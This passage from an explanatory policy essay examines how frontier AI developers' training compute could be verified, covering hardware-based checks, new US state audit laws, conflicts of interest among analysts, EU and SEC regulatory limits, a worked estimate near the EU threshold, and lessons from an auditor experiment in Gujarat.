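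Each provider sees only its own share of the work, so an auditor of Anthropic, which uses chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, would need records from all four. Developers might also disguise training as something else, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. Some developers are their own providers. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when the provider and the developer belong to one company. The provider's records are then internal evidence and deserve no more trust than the developer's own logs.

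### Checks built into chips and data centres

Hardware checks could reduce the need to trust either company's records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could verify each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. It distinguishes checking that declared work matched the developer's description from checking that there was no undeclared work. The audit of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP involves both tasks.

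They describe six ways of gathering evidence. Three rely on technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

The proposal for sensors closely resembles the worked audit. Trusted computers would repeat small parts of the declared training and check whether the results matched. Power meters would give an independent estimate of how much computation the data centre had done, and inspectors would check that the declared jobs added up to that estimate. This would make it much harder to pass off a forged log. But researchers still have to work out how accurately computation can be inferred from power use, and how to catch code and data designed to fool the partial repeat.

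Ordinary power meters and some chip security features already exist, and whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. The full technical systems don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around them until there is substantial further research. But they want methods that would work against a government determined to cheat. A company audit could probably accept weaker tools, especially where lying to the auditor is a crime.

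*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a more ambitious proposal to attach a separate processor to each AI chip. The processor could report what the chip had done in a way that others could verify. Countries would need to agree on a trusted design, supervise its manufacture and keep a register of relevant chips and data centres. Someone could try to evade the system by tampering with the devices, moving them to a secret site or stockpiling chips that don't have the processor.

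Large-scale tampering would be difficult. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in a thousand, which would give a 63% chance of sampling at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. For the 16,000 chips in the worked example, the same formula gives a chance above 99.99%, assuming the test detects a compromised device. But the system would only work for chips that carry the processor, so it can't help an auditor check a model that a developer has already trained.

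### What audit laws and the White House accord cover

New audit rules in 2026 are mainly about safety. In July, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, the audit requirement in the law, SB 315, will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

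Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each new frontier model. The report must include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments. It doesn't have to include training compute or spending.

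An audit could still cover compute indirectly. To decide whether a developer has published a report for every frontier model, an auditor needs to know which of its models exceed 10²⁶ operations. The law gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, which could include compute records. It is uncertain whether auditors will ask for them, and they could instead accept the developer's list. If a developer wrongly calculates that its only large model falls just below 10²⁶ operations, it will conclude that it doesn't need an auditor, so no auditor will check the calculation.

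California has set rules for AI auditors but has not required any audits. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for outside organisations to assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". The bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law.

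An audit of a company's spending wouldn't normally fit that definition. An audit of how a developer counts FLOP might, since SB 53's duties depend on the count, but the law containing the definition doesn't mention compute. Its requirement that auditors describe any material gaps in their evidence or access would still be very useful in a compute audit. An auditor reporting on a FLOP total would have to disclose, for example, if they never saw one supplier's bills. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". MLex reports that she sees the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements.

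The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to keep internal controls on their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The external auditor assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). The four commitments don't mention training compute or spending. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, and it leaves the companies to develop standards together (*US AI accord*, Business Standard). They could include compute records in those standards, but the accord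 doesn't require them to.

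## What intermediaries and regulators gain from accuracy

Everyone who works with compute figures has a different reason to get them right. An investment analyst wants to reach an accurate figure before other investors do, while a regulator needs one that will survive a challenge in court. These differences affect how much evidence each collects and which errors each can tolerate.

| | Who pays | Who can withdraw access | What an error costs | How fast they must act | What they may publish |
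|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit researchers | Donors and some clients | Companies that share data or hire them | A correction and some loss of trust | They choose | Anything their contracts allow |
| Investor-paid analysts | Subscribers | Industry contacts and companies that lend equipment | Clients' losses and cancelled subscriptions | Before prices move | Anything lawful, though subscribers may see it first |
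| Journalists | Readers, advertisers and owners | Sources | A correction or a libel suit | Hours or days | Whatever they can support |
| Company-paid auditors | The company under audit | The company, which can hire someone else | Lawsuits, fines or loss of a licence | By the filing date | A signed opinion, but not the client's records |
| AI regulators | Taxpayers | Lawmakers, by changing the law | A defeat in court, or a risky model that escapes its duties | Often months, since developers have a right to reply | Decisions, without trade secrets |
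| Securities regulators | In the US, Congress, which recovers the cost through fees on trades | Lawmakers, by changing the law | Losses for investors, or a defeat in court | Before a share sale; enforcement can take years | Company filings, but rarely open investigations |

### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Epoch AI gets most of its money from donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and those with a stated amount total about $50.1 million since June 2022. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A donor this important can influence Epoch AI's work without asking for a particular result, because its grants help determine which data exist. In March 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres.

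Epoch AI also works for companies whose compute it estimates. Its list of collaborations and consultations includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, along with the EU AI Office, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the investment firm Sequoia. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses any profit to support its public research. Its diversified investment portfolio includes chip and AI shares.

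To manage these conflicts, Epoch AI promises to disclose sponsorship and prefers projects with public results. One of the six questions it asks when choosing partners is about editorial independence, which is a weaker commitment than requiring independence in every contract. Some of the work is private. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers clients answers within 24 hours and monitoring of data centres that aren't in its public database.

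OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, shows how a client can limit what Epoch AI tells the public. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission before publicly revealing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI only gave it shortly before announcing its o3 model. Even then, Epoch AI didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

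Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement either. Epoch AI couldn't blame OpenAI for that, because the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying. It acknowledged that it should have been more open, and promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start. It was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive, so that it could test OpenAI's models independently.

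FrontierMath is unrelated to compute, and there is no sign that a client has altered one of Epoch AI's compute estimates. Epoch AI also publishes the assumptions behind many of those estimates, so sceptics can check the ones that might favour a client, which they can't do with private reports. For example, someone who thinks Epoch AI was generous to treat OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts as IT power can redo the calculation treating it as facility power.

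Epoch AI says it makes no policy recommendations, though it might point out that a threshold has to rise if lawmakers want it to cover only a few developers. In practice, there is little difference between the two. Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded Epoch AI, also co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, which suggested raising the EU threshold regularly, in line with the four- to five-fold annual growth in training compute. The study includes a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of the writers' organisations.

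### Analysts and journalists

SemiAnalysis, the research firm that estimated DeepSeek's hardware costs, sells compute estimates to institutional customers. One of its models covers AI chip shipments to more than 60 major buyers, another covers more than 5,000 data centres, and a third compares the supply of compute with demand at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The firm advertises "pre-consensus insights", meaning information that the rest of the market doesn't have yet. According to 鉅亨網's *AI時代最強情報商 SemiAnalysis如何左右全球半導體市場？*, a Taiwanese news article from July 2026, SemiAnalysis had about 90 employees and expected its revenue to grow from $20 million in 2025 to more than $100 million in 2026.

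Investors who pay this much for estimates have a strong interest in accuracy. If SemiAnalysis overestimates Nvidia's shipments, clients can lose money as soon as Nvidia publishes its results, and they may cancel. A non-profit that made the same error might only have to correct a chart. But clients also benefit from knowing something before everyone else, so SemiAnalysis has much less reason to make its best data public. 鉅亨網 reports complaints that paying institutions receive its reports first, and that small investors often find out why a share has fallen only after the fall.

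A 2026 dispute concerned a more direct conflict of interest. In early June, SemiAnalysis predicted that co-packaged optics, which places optical connections next to chips, wouldn't reach mass production until 2028 or 2029. Shares in optical companies fell in Taiwan and the United States, according to TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026). SemiAnalysis also published a pessimistic report on the memory used in AI chips, and shares in the memory maker Micron fell 13%. Before the end of June, SemiAnalysis and the fund manager Tema had launched two funds, one investing in optical companies and the other in memory companies. Critics accused SemiAnalysis of pushing share prices down before buying.

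The firm's supporters reply that the timing was a coincidence because a fund takes months to prepare. That is plausible, but it also implies that SemiAnalysis knew about the funds when it published the pessimistic reports, and so had good reason to mention the funds in them.

The partnership also gives SemiAnalysis a connection to Anthropic. In July, Tema ETFs announced in *Tema Photonics & Optical ETF (LAZR) Adds Anthropic as Top Holding* (2026) that the optical fund had 12.06% of its net assets in Anthropic, which was still a private company. The announcement doesn't disclose what SemiAnalysis earns from the fund. If SemiAnalysis's fee depends on the fund's size, the firm would gain from a rise in Anthropic's value while selling research on Anthropic's compute and profitability.

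SemiAnalysis depends on the industry for equipment too. Its InferenceX test compares how cheaply different chips run AI models. According to 龙玥, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*, cloud and AI companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI have donated more than $50 million of hardware for it. Some donors sell the chips or cloud services that the test helps customers compare, and could stop contributing if they disliked the results. SemiAnalysis publishes the test's configurations, so others with similar hardware can try to reproduce the results.

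Journalists rarely have a financial stake in an estimate, but they depend on sources who do. Someone who leaks a draft prospectus or a cloud bill can choose which pages to share, and can give the next document to a competing outlet. Reporters also gain more from publishing first than from waiting to learn how a figure is defined. Anthropic's prospectus confirmed most of the leaked totals for past periods, so leaked figures seem more likely to lack context than to be false.

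### What limits regulators

Regulators can demand records that companies would not give to a researcher. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission's AI Office to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order the developer to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which gives them a reason to answer carefully.

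These powers come with procedural duties. When the AI Office demands information, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it needs and set a deadline. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The developer can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. Officials must also protect trade secrets. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list doesn't have to include their training compute. The AI Office may therefore have an accurate compute total that it can't share with Epoch AI or anyone else.

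Regulators who are short of staff have their own interest in where compute thresholds are set. Erben and colleagues warn that enforcement authorities could struggle to assess every model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Their forecasts of the number of such models, for three dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. They suggest using thresholds to identify roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That may be sensible, but a high threshold also benefits busy regulators by reducing their workload, even if some of the excluded models are dangerous.

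Regulators also rely on the companies they oversee for technical knowledge. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Commission, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published details of its training methods or compute use. They therefore based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. The AI Office's outside advisers include Epoch AI, which also works for several of the developers. Few people understand large training runs well, and most of them have worked for or with a developer.

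The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a narrower purpose. It requires companies to disclose "material" information, which the Supreme Court defined in 1976 as information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Materiality has no fixed numerical threshold, and even a small misstatement can be material if, for example, it hides a crime. Because the test depends on what matters to investors, the SEC has a clear reason to care whether Anthropic misstated its compute costs, but much less reason to care whether one of its models slightly exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

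Political pressure can change what the SEC asks companies to publish. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) describes President Trump's proposal to replace quarterly reports with half-yearly ones. It suggests the idea may have come from the Long-Term Stock Exchange, in which O'Reilly discloses he is an investor. Under such a rule, Anthropic's investors might not have seen compute costs rise from $0.48 to $0.58 per dollar of revenue in one quarter. Lawsuits can also obstruct a regulator. The SEC adopted a rule on climate disclosures in 2024, but parts of it were on hold while courts considered challenges.

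### An estimate of 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a researcher estimates that a new model used 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and believes the true value is probably within a factor of three. The range runs from 3 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁵, with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ near the middle.

To work out the chance that the model is above the threshold, assume that the range is a 90% interval and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The spread of the errors, σ, is then:

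σ = ln 3 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.67

The threshold is ln(10 ÷ 9) ≈ 0.105 above the estimate on this scale, or about 0.16σ, so the true value has a 44% chance of exceeding it. That chance changes little with the researcher's confidence in the range. It is 45% if the range is an 80% interval and 43% if it is a 95% interval.

The researcher can publish the estimate straight away, as long as they include the range. The estimate is precise enough for many purposes because, on a trend that grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of three shifts a model's place on the trend by only about eight months. If better data arrive later, the researcher can correct the entry, and the developer will have lost little.

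A regulator can't base a classification on the same estimate. If ten models had this estimate and independent errors, about four would be above the threshold. Classifying all ten as above it would impose unjustified legal duties on about six developers, any of whom could go to court, while classifying none as above it would let about four models avoid risk evaluations and incident reports. The law's presumption also depends on the compute the developer actually used, so a published estimate isn't enough to trigger it.

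A 44% chance is still a very good reason to ask for records. Developers are supposed to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has met or will meet the threshold. If no notice has arrived, the AI Office can ask this developer for its calculation and the evidence behind it. Erben and colleagues recommend relying mainly on hardware records, because cloud providers may be able to confirm chip-hours, which also reveal less about a model's design than parameter and token counts do. They would accept totals and averages instead of a log from every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, which would make individual logs very hard to use.

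The answer could surprise both the researcher and the regulator. Imagine the records show that the model has 150 billion active parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × N × D gives 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exactly the researcher's estimate. But the records also show that a private model with 500 billion parameters generated 8 trillion tokens of text for the project, and that the developer trained on half of them. Under the Commission's guidelines, all 8 trillion count:

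2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The cumulative total is 1.7 × 10²⁵. Even if this is 30% too high, the model is above the threshold. The researcher estimated the model's own training perfectly, but could not have discovered the private text from public data, however carefully they worked.

The developer could still argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. If the AI Office disagrees, it will have records to show a court. But the process could take months, and people may already be using the model. During that time, the public may have only the researcher's uncertain estimate.

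### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor could check the developer's records for the regulator, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who reports bad news. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to remove this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The system's safeguards seemed strong. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors apparently didn't take all the measurements.

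The two-year experiment covered 473 factories near Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, according to 3ie, which funds and publishes evaluations of development programmes. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
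- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to pay for real measurements.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

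Duflo and colleagues scored auditors' accuracy by subtracting the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged the results for air and water separately, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average.

Under the old system, 29% of audit reports falsely showed a pollution reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below it, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low number. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than a better group of auditors.

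Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories, and the dirtiest factories had made the largest reductions. Factories had reason to worry about accurate reports because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten in the year before the study.

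The four changes took effect together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe if no one repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win work if auditors weren't assigned at random.

The basic conflict is the same in AI. A developer that hires its own compute auditor can choose one who accepts a low count, and an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could collect fees from all developers, assign the auditors and pay a second team to repeat part of the count. The Gujarat results also suggest that if many developers declared totals just below 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator should start its extra checks with those totals. But such a cluster wouldn't prove that anyone had lied,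 because some developers may plan smaller training runs to stay below the threshold, which is legal.

The design's repeat checks would be much harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney and take its own sample. But a compute auditor arrives after the training run has finished, and a second auditor who reads the same logs will miss the same deleted jobs. Repeat checks of compute would therefore need separate evidence, such as cloud bills or power data.

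There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. With hundreds of audits, checking a fifth of them reveals which auditors are unreliable. If a regulator received only ten compute audits a year and checked two at random, a single false one would have an 80% chance of going undetected. The regulator should therefore repeat all ten, which would cost little compared with the training runs. Finding enough qualified auditors without ties to a developer would be harder, and companies would object to showing trade secrets to someone they hadn't chosen. Leading AI developers also have far more money to spend on lawyers and lobbying than the small and medium-sized factories in the Gujarat study, each of which reported capital investment of less than about $2 million.

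### Three places to send the figures

A developer could publish its compute figures, report them confidentially to a regulator, or disclose them to investors under securities law. It could also do all three in different levels of detail. People disagree mainly about which route to rely on.

Public disclosure lets anyone check a figure against other evidence, including people neither the company nor the regulator would have chosen. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, study models that developers use for their own research. They argue that disclosures create a record that outsiders can use to test a company's later claims. Information about how a developer divides its compute could also give early warning that it is automating its research.

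The most serious objection is that publication could speed up the competition that worries the public. If a developer revealed that it had moved a large share of its compute to internal AI research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. Compute figures could also reveal a new training run long before the model's release. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can publish broad summaries and delay sensitive details. Delay works well for a model's total training compute, which remains useful a year later, but less well for how a company currently divides its compute, because a warning is of little use a year late.

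Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish a summary and confidentially give regulators or trusted outside experts details such as chip-hours. Regulators would get better data than any outside estimate, and competitors would learn little.

But the public can't tell whether a regulator does anything with a confidential report. Gujarat's regulator received factories' audit reports every year and barely examined them, because it assumed they were unreliable. Industry asked a court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up. Supporters of confidential reporting can reply that regulators should publish information about their own work. The AI Office could report how many developers it asked for records, how many totals it checked and how many changed as a result, without naming a company or giving a FLOP figure. It could also tell researchers how far their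 public estimates were from the confidential totals on average. These measures would make neglect easier to notice, though outsiders would still have to trust the regulator's account of individual cases.

The case for using securities law is that it already has auditors, courts and penalties. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to explain which AI risks are material, require a section on AI in companies' annual reports, and make companies report serious AI incidents on the form they use for urgent news. Their model is a 2023 rule that gives companies four business days to report a cyberattack after deciding it is material. They also want the SEC to punish misleading claims about AI, since companies tend to publish good news. Of the more than 7,800 urgent-news filings on AI that the researchers examined, about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. The researchers prefer securities law to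 "arbitrary technical thresholds" because investors and courts already understand financial harm.

But a training run can matter to regulators without mattering to investors. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million. That is 0.1% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, far too little for most investors to care about. Developers that remain private can also avoid most of these duties, so Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse 2012 changes that made it easier for large companies to stay private.

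Defenders of securities law could reply that breaking an AI law may be material to investors even if the training run was cheap. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, so a fine of 3% of that year's turnover would be at least $1 billion. A company facing such a fine would probably have to tell its investors, but it could describe the investigation and the possible cost without publishing the model's training compute.
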